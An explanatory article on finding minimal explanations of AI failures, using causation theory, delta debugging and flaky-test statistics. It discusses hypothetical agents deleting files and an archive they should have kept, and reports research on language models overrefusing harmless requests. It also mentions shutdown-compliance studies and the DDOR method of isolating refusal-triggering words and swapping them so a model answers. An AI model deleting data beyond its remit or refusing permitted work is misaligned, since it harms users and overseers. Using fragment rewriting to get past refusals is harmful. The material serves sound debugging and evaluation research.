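# Minimal explanations of unsafe AI behaviour

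## What counts as a smallest explanation of a failure

A minimal explanation of unsafe AI behaviour is the smallest set of facts, inputs or internal parts that accounts for something harmful or forbidden that an AI system did. Engineers and auditors look for such explanations after an incident because the full record is usually too long to act on. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks autonomously with tools such as a file system or a web browser, can produce thousands of lines of reasoning and commands before it does damage. Depending on their access, investigators may look for the shortest prompt that still sets off the behaviour, the fewest instructions that conflict, the smallest change that would have prevented the harm, or the smallest part of the network that produces the behaviour. The methods come largely from software debugging, logic and the philosophy of causation.

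Both words in "smallest explanation" are ambiguous. An "explanation" can be a set of facts that is enough to cause the failure or a set of facts to change in order to prevent it, and the two sets can differ. "Smallest" can mean that nothing in the set is superfluous, even if a much shorter set would also work, or that no shorter set would work.

### Failures, sufficient sets and preventing sets

A failure is a run of the system that shows the unsafe behaviour under investigation. To identify failures, investigators need a failure test, which is a repeatable check with a yes-or-no answer. The test could be whether the file was missing when the run ended, but not whether the agent was reckless, because that doesn't specify what to check.

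A sufficient set is a set of facts, inputs or parts that produces the failure however everything else varies within a stated range. For neural networks that classify inputs, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, hold the features in the set at their actual values and let every other feature move within a chosen distance of its original value. The set is sufficient only if the network's decision never changes. Other researchers let the remaining features take any value at all. A set that is sufficient under a narrow range may not be under a wider one, so a claim of sufficiency is incomplete without its range.

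A preventing set is a set of facts or inputs that, if changed together, stops the failure. Researchers usually call this a contrastive or counterfactual explanation. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a loan to illustrate the difference between answering "why" and answering "why not". Alice does not qualify because she earns $20,000 a year, which answers "why", and she would have qualified on $35,000, which answers "why not". Both answers concern her income, but when several facts are involved, the two answers can concern different facts.

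### A deleted file

Suppose an agent deletes a file that it should have kept, and that four facts held at the time:

- A: the user had given a vague order to clean up.
- B: the agent had write permission for the folder.
- C: the agent's memory contained a stale note that put the file on the list of a purge service, which has access rights of its own.
- D: there was a deadline.

The file disappears if (A and B) or C. The deadline has no effect. The alternatives are all the combinations of these facts holding or not holding.

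Four facts can form sixteen sets, counting the empty one. Ten are sufficient: the eight that contain C, plus {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Of these, only {A, B} and {C} have no superfluous facts, and {C} is the smaller.

A preventing set has to block every route to the failure, so it must contain C and at least one of A and B. Six of the sixteen sets meet this condition, and the minimal ones are {A, C} and {B, C}.

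| Set | Enough to delete the file? | Does changing it save the file? |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | No | No |
| {C} | Yes, and the smallest such set | No |
| {A, B} | Yes, with nothing superfluous | No |
| {A, C} | Yes, but A is superfluous | Yes, with nothing superfluous |
| {B, C} | Yes, but B is superfluous | Yes, with nothing superfluous |
| {D} | No | No |

If an engineer learns that the stale note was enough to cause the file's deletion, and so clears only the note, the file will be lost again because the clean-up order and the write permission are still in place. To save the file, the engineer has to clear the note and either reword the order or withdraw the permission.

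### Three grades of minimality

A sufficient set is one-removal minimal, which software testers call 1-minimal, if removing any single element makes it insufficient. It is subset-minimal if no proper subset is sufficient, no matter how many elements are removed at once. It is smallest, or cardinality-minimal, if no set with fewer elements is sufficient, even one made of entirely different elements. The same three grades of minimality apply to preventing sets.

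Every smallest set is subset-minimal, and every subset-minimal set is one-removal minimal, but neither converse always holds. In the file example, {A, B} is subset-minimal but not smallest, because {C} has only one element.

*Lecture 9*, a set of Purdue University slides on software testing, gives an example of a one-removal minimal input that is far from the smallest. A program fails whenever its input contains equal, non-zero numbers of the letters A, B and C, so it fails on AAAABBBBCCCC. This string is one-removal minimal because removing any one letter makes the numbers unequal and stops the failure. Removing any two letters also stops it. But if we remove one A, one B and one C, the program still fails, and doing this twice more leaves ABC, which is a quarter of the original length.

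Such cases arise only when the failure test is not monotone. A test is monotone if a set that passes as sufficient still passes when elements are added. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) gives "the set has at least K elements" as an example of a monotone test and "the set has an odd number of elements" as an example of one that isn't. Under the second test, a set of three passes, no set of two does, and a set of one passes again.

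For a monotone test, one-removal minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent. Let S be a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any single element is removed. If a smaller set T inside S were also sufficient, at least one element x would be in S but not in T, so S without x would still contain T. By monotonicity, S without x would then be sufficient, which contradicts the assumption that no single element can be removed.

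Strict sufficiency is always monotone. If a set of elements produces the failure whatever the other elements are, it still does so when some of the others are held fixed. Investigators often run a quicker test, which is not monotone. They remove lines from the agent's context, run it once more and see whether it fails. One of those lines may be a reminder to ask before deleting anything. If the agent fails only when the reminder is missing, adding an element has turned a failing case into a safe one.

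Preventing sets need not be monotone either. Amgoud and Cooper describe a classifier that picks an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the mountain if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Starting from mild weather and climbing, any change to either one alone alters the decision, but changing both, to freezing and skiing, leaves it the same.

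### Deleting facts one by one

The usual way to find a subset-minimal sufficient set is to start with every element and try removing them one at a time, putting an element back only if what remains is no longer sufficient. Bassan and colleagues give this as the standard procedure for neural networks. On the file example, it takes four checks.

If the procedure tests A, B, C and D in that order, it first removes A, because {B, C, D} is still sufficient thanks to C. It removes B for the same reason. It keeps C, because removing it would leave only D, the deadline, which does not lead to any deletion on its own. It then removes D and ends with {C}.

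If the procedure starts with C, it removes C because {A, B, D} is still sufficient. Neither A nor B can then be removed, but D can, so the procedure ends at {A, B}.

Both results are correct. Of the 24 possible orders, the eight that try C before both A and B end at {A, B}, and the other sixteen end at {C}. An investigator who ran the procedure once and got {A, B} would have a correct, subset-minimal explanation, but it would not reveal that the stale note exists. Running the procedure again in another order is an easy way to check for other explanations, though no fixed number of repeats guarantees finding every minimal set.

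A single pass of removals is enough here because sufficiency is monotone, so an element that was needed in the larger set is still needed after the set shrinks. If the test is not monotone, investigators have to repeat the pass until no single element can be removed. Even then, they have established only one-removal minimality, and removing several elements together might still leave a sufficient set.

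Finding the smallest set is much harder because it generally requires ruling out every smaller candidate, and forty facts already have more than a trillion subsets. In a blog post on programs that shrink crash-inducing inputs, MacIver (2019) calls doing this perfectly "basically impossible" for that reason. Nearly all such programs simplify a known failing input until no further change works or the user loses patience. Bassan and colleagues report a similar gap for neural networks. Finding a subset-minimal explanation takes a number of checks proportional to the number of features, while finding a smallest one can take exponentially many, and each check is itself a hard computational problem. The makers of a tool that labels its output "minimal" seldom mean the strongest grade, so it is worth finding out which one they mean.

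### Roots in the philosophy of causation

Philosophers studied the structure of the file example long before AI agents could delete files. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) asks what experts mean when they say a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been nothing inflammable nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right spot. Mackie's answer was that the short-circuit belonged to a group of conditions that were sufficient together, but would not have been sufficient without it. He called it an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The whole group has no redundant members, so it is a minimal sufficient condition, which is the same as a subset-minimal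 sufficient set. Some of its members can be absences, such as the lack of a sprinkler.

The clean-up order and the write permission are both INUS conditions of the deletion, which means that each is insufficient alone but is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient, though not necessary, for the deletion. The stale note is sufficient on its own, a case that Mackie includes under the phrase "at least an INUS condition". The deadline is neither an INUS condition nor sufficient on its own.

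Mackie also had a counterpart to the stated range of alternatives, the "causal field", which is the background that the person asking takes for granted. He argued that something is a cause only relative to this field. If the investigator considers only agents with write permission, then B belongs to the background and {A} is sufficient by itself. {A} is then as short as {C}, so the same incident no longer has a unique smallest explanation once the range changes.

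Mackie's account has trouble, however, when two sufficient conditions are present at once, as in the file example. In his own example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws in a burning cigarette butt. On his analysis, saying that one thing caused another usually implies that no rival sufficient condition was present. So neither the lightning nor the cigarette counts as a cause, and he thought ordinary speakers would hesitate too. The NESS test, a descendant of his idea, gives a firmer answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes the test, which the legal theorist Richard Wright developed and courts have applied. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect but would not have been sufficient without that condition. By this test, the order,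 the permission and the note are causes, and the deadline is not.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl include minimality in their definition of an actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event. They require that the proposed cause and the effect both happened, that changing the cause would, under suitable conditions, undo the effect, and that no smaller part of the proposed cause meets those two requirements. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, justifies the last requirement with the example of a smoker who starts a fire by dropping a lit cigarette and also happens to sneeze. Without that requirement, the sneeze would count as part of a cause of the fire.

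Which causes satisfy the clause depends on the "suitable conditions". The 2001 and 2005 versions allow us to suppose that other facts had been different. Without the clean-up order, the file's deletion would have depended on the note, so the note counts as a cause by itself. The order and the permission also count, by similar reasoning. The 2015 version only allows us to hold other facts at their actual values. No single fact then qualifies, because the other route would have deleted the file anyway. The causes become {A, C} and {B, C}, which are the minimal preventing sets. Mackie's and Halpern's definitions therefore give different answers about the same deletion, even though both require minimality. Mackie's applies that requirement to sets of facts that were enough for the result, while Halpern's applies it to sets whose change would have prevented the result.

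The smallest sufficient set and the smallest preventing set differ here because both routes to the failure were open. Halpern discusses a prisoner who dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. The same formula describes the file case. If the second man does not shoot, the third man's shot is the only cause. Likewise, if the agent had lacked write permission, both sets would have contained only the note.

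A more detailed record of events can also change which events count as causes. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Once the model includes whose rock hit, Suzy's throw is the cause and Billy's is not, even though Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. If the agent's trace (the record of its reasoning, its actions and what it got back) shows that the purge service removed the file before the agent reached the clean-up order, the same reasoning makes the stale note the only cause, even though clearing the note would not have saved the file.

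### Whether smaller is better

Researchers mostly assume that short explanations are worth the effort. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) describe a common assumption that smaller explanations give better interpretations. They attribute it to several earlier papers, including Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 paper on Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of features nearly sufficient for a prediction. By 2026 the same group was calling it the prevailing consensus. However, this is a claim about readers, so no theorem about networks can establish it.

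An explanation should leave out irrelevant factors. One that included the deadline, for example, could lead an engineer to waste a week on scheduling. Removing irrelevant factors produces a subset-minimal set, but preferring {C} to {A, B} because it has one fewer element requires a further argument.

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) deny that shorter explanations are always better, an assumption they attribute to Halpern and Pearl, among others. In their counterexample, Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone and wants to confront whoever was responsible. His two roommates, Charlie and Dana, both drank some. "Charlie took it" is true, and Charlie's theft alone would account for the missing milk, but this answer doesn't tell Bob about Dana. In the model that Harding and colleagues propose, an explanation is valuable to the extent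 that it improves the listener's decisions, and the speaker weighs that value against the effort of producing and understanding it. Naming both roommates is better if the two answers take equal effort, but the speaker will prefer the shorter answer, though it helps Bob less, if the longer one takes enough extra effort.

The engineer with the missing file is in Bob's position. {C} is a correct answer to what was enough to delete the file, but a poor guide to preventing the next deletion. Experiments are needed to find out whether overseers (the engineers, auditors, managers and regulators who must decide what to do about a system) make better decisions with the shortest explanation. Harding and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms.

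## Turning the failure into a test that can be repeated

Most methods for finding a small explanation make a change, apply the failure test, and keep or undo the change depending on the result. They don't refer back to the original incident, so if the test picks out the wrong runs, the resulting explanation will be small but explain the wrong thing. John Regehr, a computer scientist who works on compiler testing, warns that C-Reduce, a tool for shrinking C programs, tends to give users what they asked for instead of what they wanted.

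*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) lists three assumptions behind delta debugging, the standard algorithm for shrinking a failing input. The test should be monotone, unambiguous and consistent. Unambiguous means that if two sets of elements each produce the failure, the elements they share also produce it. Consistent means that every candidate gets a definite yes or no. The deleted file case is ambiguous, because {A, B} and {C} each lead to the deletion but share no elements. Tests of AI agents are usually inconsistent too, since the same input can lead to a failure in one run and not in the next.

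### What counts as the failure

Suppose that in the file example the clean-up order (A) alone makes the agent try to delete the file, and the agent's write permission (B) determines whether the attempt succeeds. The stale note (C) acts through the purge service instead. The explanation then depends on which test the investigator picks.

| Failure test | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal preventing sets |
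|---|---|---|
| The file is missing when the run ends | {C}, {A, B} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| The agent ran a delete command and the system allowed it | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| The agent ran a delete command, allowed or not | {A} | {A} |

Someone who has to protect the data needs the test that checks whether a file is missing. A developer who wants to explain the agent's behaviour should count attempts, because a blocked attempt shows the same behaviour as a successful one. Two research teams studying whether models comply with shutdown also measured compliance in different ways.

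Investigators also have to decide how strict the test should be. A strict test might count only permanent deletion, while a lenient one would also count moving the file to a trash folder or erasing its contents. It's best to settle these cases before the reduction starts, because a program that tries hundreds of odd variants will probably produce some of them.

Some failures depend on both what the model did and whether it was justified. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, study overrefusal, where a language model turns down a harmless request. They shrink the request while the model still refuses it. One of their examples asks how to create a misleading email for a security awareness training exercise, and it shrinks to "create misleading". The model still refuses this fragment, but the fragment omits the training exercise, the detail that made the refusal unreasonable. Zhou and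 colleagues therefore judge harmfulness separately. They have a language model write new, complete requests around the fragments, and several models then score these requests and discard any that are unsafe or ambiguous.

### Choosing and checking the judge

A program is the best way to check plain facts, such as whether a file exists or a refund went through, because it costs little to run and gives the same answer every time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that reruns an agent's steps to find the one that caused a failure. Users can supply their own test, but Shah prefers rule-based tests for any result that people need to trust, because a model used as a judge adds its own noise.

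A language model may be the only practical judge for questions that are hard to reduce to rules, such as whether a message misled a customer. Using several models doesn't guarantee correct labels. Zhou and colleagues report many mislabelled prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 supposedly harmless requests that a group of models had filtered. People can settle difficult cases but can't read every run in a long reduction, so their time is better spent checking the automatic judge.

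To check the judge, people label a sample of runs without seeing its verdicts, then count missed failures and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and the judge misses 10% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless runs. It flags 45 failures and about 48 harmless runs, so more than half of its alarms are false, although its overall accuracy is about 95%. The sample should include shortened cases, because deleting lines produces strange contexts that the judge may handle badly.

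When the judge misses a failure, the reducer (the program that removes parts) puts back a part it could have left out, so the explanation includes something unnecessary, like the deadline in the file example. When the judge reports a failure that didn't happen, the reducer removes a part needed to reproduce the original failure.

False alarms are usually worse than missed failures. If the test misses a failure, the reducer keeps a useless part that a later pass can still remove. But a simple reducer never restores a part it has thrown out, so after a false alarm it is left with a case that doesn't fail. If the true failure condition is monotone, no smaller version of that case fails either. Investigators can catch this by rerunning the final case many times, and can recover if they saved the earlier versions.

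### How many runs are enough

Randomness causes tests to miss failures even when the judge is perfect. Shah notes that hosted models vary between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words, because of rounding effects and the way providers batch requests. A local model with a fixed random seed can repeat a run exactly. Fourteen runs with the same seed therefore provide no more information than one, so estimating a failure rate requires different seeds.

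If a failure appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 20%, an investigator who deletes an irrelevant line and tests the result ten times has an 11% chance of seeing no failures and wrongly concluding that the line was needed. Thirteen runs reduce that chance to 5.5%, and fourteen to 4.4%.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. The 95% bound is the failure rate p at which n clean runs would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse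 effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30.

| Clean runs | Chance of this if the failure rate is 20% | Exact 95% upper bound on the rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 26% | 30% |
| 14 | 4.4% | 19% | 21% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | Less than one in a billion | 3.0% | 3% |

Fourteen clean runs are therefore reasonable evidence that a change affected a failure that used to appear 20% of the time, but they are also compatible with a remaining rate of 19%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. These bounds assume that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n. The rule also applies to the judge's false alarms. If it raises none on 100 harmless runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

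A reduction tests many removals, and each test can miss the failure by chance. Suppose a context contains 40 irrelevant lines and the failure rate stays at 20% as the reducer removes them. If it tests each removal 14 times, there is an 83% chance that at least one irrelevant line remains after the pass. Getting that chance below 5% takes 30 runs per removal.

More runs also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If one failure in 30 runs is enough for a candidate to pass, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate will pass a harmless candidate 26% of the time. Even with a perfect judge, a candidate whose failure rate has fallen from 20% to 2% would pass 45% of the time. Comparing the candidate's failure rate with the original's is safer.

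Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, do this for an elevator dispatcher and a simulated robot steered by a neural network. They sort the original failures into clusters and pick the most common kind. They run each candidate 30 times and accept it if it produces that kind of failure at a similar or higher rate and the failures have statistically similar characteristics. The cutoff for a similar rate is an odds ratio of 1.68. A significance test on the rates alone would be too lenient, because a drop from six failures in 30 runs to two in 30 is not significant (p is about 0.25), even though the rate has fallen by two thirds.

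Running every candidate 30 times is slow, so Valle and colleagues also built a faster version. It provisionally accepts a candidate that reproduces the failure in a single run, and uses the 30 runs only for candidates that don't and for the final result. If the longer check fails, it goes back to an earlier saved version. The median running time fell in all nine scenarios, though the difference was statistically significant in only three.

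They also found that the reduced cases failed more reliably than the originals, and hypothesized that a shorter run leaves less room for unrelated random events. If this also holds for AI agents, later experiments on reduced cases would need far fewer runs. Suppose an experimenter wants to check whether a change has removed a failure. If the failure normally appears in 20% of runs, it takes fourteen runs without it to give about the same evidence as two would if it normally appeared in 80%.

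### Slippage

An explanation can be wrong even if the judge is right about every run, because a case can fail for more than one reason. Software testers call it slippage when the reduced case fails for a different reason from the original. Suppose the agent deleted the file on the user's order, and the test checks only whether the file is missing. A reducer could drop the order and the permission but keep the stale note, leaving a case in which the purge service removes the file and the agent does nothing. This reduced case would explain why the file is missing, but not why the agent deleted it in the original.

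Measurements of slippage come mostly from compiler testing. In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues shrank thousands of randomly generated programs that exposed bugs in GCC, a C compiler, or in SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. Shrinking changed which bug was triggered in only one of the 2,501 programs that crashed GCC and 15 of the 1,298 that GCC compiled incorrectly, but in 23% of the SpiderMonkey programs. Chen and colleagues suspect the SpiderMonkey rate was higher because the version they tested had more bugs, so shrinking a program was more likely to trigger a different one. Language models may be closer to SpiderMonkey, since many different prompts can lead a model to the same forbidden output.

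The rate of slippage also depends on the reducer. In *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, Holmes, Groce and Alipour found slippage in only 3 of 113 SpiderMonkey cases with a simpler reducer that deleted whole lines. They attribute the earlier 23% to a more aggressive reducer, which also deleted single characters and rewrote code. In a separate experiment, they planted pairs of bugs in a small program. Slightly over 8% of the tests slipped, but the rate was as high as 83% for some pairs, so a low average doesn't mean that slippage is unlikely in a particular investigation.

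Vague tests make slippage more likely. Regehr writes in *Reducers are Fuzzers* that slippage happens all the time with segmentation faults (crashes from illegal memory access), because one looks much like another.

A reduction can also produce a case for which the test is no longer meaningful. Regehr's *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* describes shrinking a C program that a compiler translates incorrectly. Some C code has "undefined behaviour", meaning that the language standard lets the compiler do anything with it, so a strange result from such code doesn't prove that the compiler has a bug. With a check for undefined behaviour, the reduction ended at just under 4 KB. Without the check it reached 1 KB, but the shorter program wrote outside the bounds of its memory, so it was not evidence of a compiler bug. A prompt reduced to gibberish has a similar problem, because the model's response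 to it may have little to do with the incident.

Slippage can also mislead whoever repairs the system. In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) use language models to translate COBOL, an old business language, into C, and then to repair the translations using inputs that make them fail. They warn that reducing those inputs too early can push the model towards "overly specific fixes". In their example, one branch of a program crashes on the input "abc" and another on "ab", while "a" works. If the test checks only for a crash, reduction shortens "abc" to "ab", which no longer triggers the bug in the "abc" branch. SEDCoT therefore gives the model the full inputs in the early rounds of repair and reduced ones only in the last.

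Experiments by Entin and colleagues show that reduction helps. Without it, the average share of tests that the translated programs passed fell with all four models, for example from 72% to 59% with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers didn't try reducing the inputs earlier, so only the example supports postponing reduction. Waiting is still a sensible precaution when different causes can produce the same test result.

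### Detecting slippage

The easiest safeguard against a reduction slipping to another bug is a more specific failure test. Hypothesis, a testing tool that MacIver works on, counts a candidate as failing only if the same type of error comes from the same line of code. For an agent, the equivalent might be the same command, on the same file, through the same tool. A test that is too specific will miss failures, though, because an agent can delete a file with several different commands. Hypothesis also saves successful reductions and replays them on the next run. If a reduction slipped to a bug that someone has since fixed, the search resumes from the point where it slipped.

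If an agent writes out its reasoning, investigators can compare its reasoning in the original and reduced cases. If the agent first wrote that it was following the clean-up order, but in the reduced case writes that the file looks like a duplicate, the failure in the reduced case probably has a different cause. Matching reasoning is weaker evidence that the cause is the same, because what a model writes doesn't always reflect what drove its choice.

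A more direct check is to apply the fix that the reduced case suggests to the original case. To identify bugs in a similar way, Chen and colleagues tried to build a version of the software for each bug with only that bug fixed, then looked for the version that changed a test case's behaviour. They managed this for only some of the bugs and had to classify other cases by hand, partly because some patches changed tens of thousands of lines. The check is easier with prompts. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, and the reduction points to the word "kill" as the cause. Replacing it with "terminate" in the full question gets a helpful answer, which supports the diagnosis.

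If the original still fails after the fix, the reduction may have slipped, or the original may have had two routes to the failure, as with the deleted file. If clearing the stale note didn't save the file, investigators could test which explanation is right by restoring the note and removing the clean-up order instead. If the file still disappears, the note was a second route. If the file survives, the note was not enough to cause the deletion in the original case, and the reduction slipped.

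## Cutting the failing case down to a minimal counterexample

Once investigators have a reliable test for the failure, a program can shorten the failing case to a minimal counterexample, one that stops failing if any part of it is removed.

Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) automated the reduction of failing test cases for software in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*. At the time, the Mozilla web browser's developers had more than 370 bug reports waiting to be simplified and were offering rewards to volunteers who would do it by hand. Hildebrandt and Zeller's algorithm, ddmin, is still the core of most delta debugging tools.

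### How ddmin works

ddmin treats the failing input as a list of elements, such as characters, lines or sentences, and works as follows:

1. Split the list into two pieces of about the same size.
2. Test each piece on its own. If one of them produces the failure, discard everything else and return to step 1.
3. If none does, test each complement, which is the whole list minus one piece. If a complement produces the failure, discard the missing piece and return to step 2 with the remaining pieces.
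4. If no complement does either, cut the pieces in half and return to step 2. Stop if every piece is already a single element.

Suppose an agent deletes a company's archive after reading a prompt of eight sentences. The third sentence tells it to free up disk space, and the sixth says the archive folder holds temporary files. The agent deletes the archive whenever the prompt contains both. The other six, on matters such as tone and formatting, make no difference.

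| Test | Sentences in the prompt | Does the agent delete the archive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4; 5–8 | No |
| 3–6 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | No |
| 7 | 3–8 | Yes, so ddmin discards 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No |
| 9 | 3–6 | Yes, so it discards 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | No |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | No |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Yes, so it discards 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Yes, so it discards 5 |

ddmin finds the two sentences in 16 tests. Along the way it comes back to 12 combinations that it has already tested, but it can look up those results. If the failure is random and each test takes 30 runs, the whole reduction takes 480 runs.

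Removing the sentences one at a time, as in the file example, would have taken only eight tests. ddmin is faster on long inputs when most of the content is irrelevant to the failure. If one line out of 1,024 causes the failure by itself, removing lines one at a time takes 1,024 tests, while ddmin needs at most 20 because it discards half of the remaining lines each time. In the best case, ddmin takes 2 log₂ n tests for n elements.

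In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n tests for an input of n elements. This happens if no test reproduces the failure until the pieces are single elements, which takes 4n tests, and ddmin then finds each later deletion only on the last complement it tries, which adds n² − n. Real inputs usually need far fewer tests. Hildebrandt and Zeller used ddmin to reduce a 755-character program that crashed the GCC compiler to 77 characters. This took about 730 tests, compared with more than 570,000 in the worst case.

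The last few deletions can take more tests than all the others. In a run that Zeller describes in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a program called FLEX crashed on an input of a million random characters. ddmin cut the input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) recommends running delta debugging automatically whenever a test fails. That is reasonable when a test takes a fraction of a second, but when each test needs 30 runs of an AI agent, it makes more sense to stop once the case is short enough to read.

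### Why the result may not be the smallest

ddmin stops only after it has tried to remove each remaining element on its own, so its result is one-removal minimal, but it doesn't try every pair or larger group.

Suppose the fifth and seventh lines of the prompt are now an opening and a closing tag around the sixth, and the agent's software rejects any prompt with an unmatched tag. Removing only one of the tags stops the failure, but removing both preserves it. ddmin ends with lines 3, 5, 6 and 7, even though lines 3 and 6 would be enough. An overseer might wrongly conclude that the tags contributed to the deletion.

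In an earlier blog post, MacIver describes a stronger goal called "interval minimality", in which no contiguous run of elements, whatever its length, can be removed without losing the failure. He argues that reaching it takes no more work in the worst case than one-removal minimality. Meeting this goal would remove a pair of tags with nothing left between them, but it wouldn't help here because the sixth line, which the failure needs, is between the tags.

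As in the file example, the result is also only one of the minimal sets, and there may be others.

### Using structure and probabilities

Deleting arbitrary characters mostly produces nonsense. Towards the end of the GCC run, one deletion after another left an invalid program. Tools such as HDD, Perses and C-Reduce avoid this waste by following the structure of the input. They generally parse it into a tree and run ddmin on lists of its branches (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*), so they can remove a whole function or tagged block in one go. Tao and Xue point out that correct syntax doesn't guarantee a meaningful program. A reducer might delete the line that defines a variable and keep the line that uses it.

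Another variant, ProbDD, estimates the probability that each element is necessary, then tries deleting the group with the highest expected number of deletions. This number is s(1 − p)ˢ for a group of s elements that each have probability p of being necessary. If the failure disappears, ProbDD raises the probability for each element in the group. In Zhang and colleagues' eight-element example, the probabilities start at 0.25 and ProbDD tries to delete four elements at a time. As attempts fail, the probabilities rise to 0.37 and then 0.61, and the groups shrink to two elements and then one.

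On 76 test cases, ProbDD needed 52% fewer tests and 27% less time than ddmin, and the sizes of their final results did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues attributed the savings to skipping two kinds of wasted work, testing small pieces on their own and repeating earlier tests. ProbDD's probabilities mattered little, since a version that replaced them with simple counters did equally well.

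However, ProbDD doesn't guarantee even one-removal minimality, because once it has failed to remove an element on its own, it never tries that element again. This is safe only if the test is monotone. Tao and Xue's method skips tests more readily when the results so far have been more monotone. It took 22% less time than ProbDD and left programs that were 3% smaller.

### Finding the words that trigger a refusal

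DDOR, the system that Zhou and colleagues built to study overrefusal, looks for a "minimal refusal-triggering fragment", a part of the prompt that the model refuses, but no longer refuses if any one unit is missing. DDOR uses sentences as units until only one sentence is left, and then uses words. It skips step 2 of ddmin and tests only complements, which would cut the archive example from 16 tests to 12. The prompts in the study were short, and DDOR needed an average of 11 calls to the model for each prompt from XSTest, a hand-written collection, and 18 for each prompt from OR-Bench.

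DDOR uses a small language model to judge whether a response is a refusal. On 400 of the responses, which three experts labelled, the judge missed no refusals and mistook six other responses for refusals. DDOR runs the model under test at temperature 0 during the reduction but doesn't repeat each test many times, so some fragments may still depend on chance.

In the Python example from the previous section, the fragment is the single word "kill". A one-word fragment is always minimal, because removing the word leaves an empty prompt. The evidence for the diagnosis here is therefore the successful switch to "terminate", not the fragment's minimality.

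Zhou and colleagues tested DDOR on six models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemma 3 1B, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Starting from OR-Bench, they used the fragments to generate 962 to 1,225 new harmless requests per model, with two fragments in each. On average, the models refused 57% of these requests, compared with 49% of the original OR-Bench prompts. Rewriting whole prompts instead gave only 141 to 358 usable prompts per model, of which the models refused 42% on average. Five of the six models refused fewer than 18% of the prompts from ORFuzz, an earlier tool that uses a language model to mutate prompts.

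Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of fragments per prompt on Qwen3-30B. The model refused 30% of the new prompts with one fragment, 38% with two, and 31% with three. In the one-fragment case, the model refuses the fragment when it stands alone but usually answers a harmless request that contains it. The fragment is therefore a minimal counterexample, but not a sufficient set if the range of alternatives includes new surrounding text.

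DDOR also used the fragments to repair refused prompts, by having a language model replace only the fragment with a safer synonym. Zhou and colleagues compared this with rewriting the whole prompt. The table gives the share of refused prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Model | OR-Bench, whole prompt | OR-Bench, fragment only | XSTest, whole prompt | XSTest, fragment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
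| gpt-oss-20b | 50% | 40% | 66% | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72% | 62% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 46% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59% | 46% | 81% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 73% | 57% | 96% | 83% |

Rewriting the whole prompt repaired more OR-Bench prompts than fixing only the fragment DDOR returned. This held for every model, by 12 percentage points on average, and also on XSTest with Gemma. Zhou and colleagues attribute the OR-Bench result to leftover triggers. DDOR returns one fragment per prompt, so fixing that fragment leaves any others in place. OR-Bench prompts average 18 words and XSTest prompts eight, so an OR-Bench prompt has more room for a second phrase that triggers a refusal. The deleted-file example had the same problem, since clearing the stale note left the clean-up order in force.

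Replacing only the fragment keeps the OR-Bench prompts closer to their original meaning, with a similarity score of about 0.89 compared with 0.83 for whole-prompt rewriting. Its advantage on XSTest is less certain because the comparison seems to involve few prompts. For example, DeepSeek's two percentages match 12 and 10 repairs out of 13.

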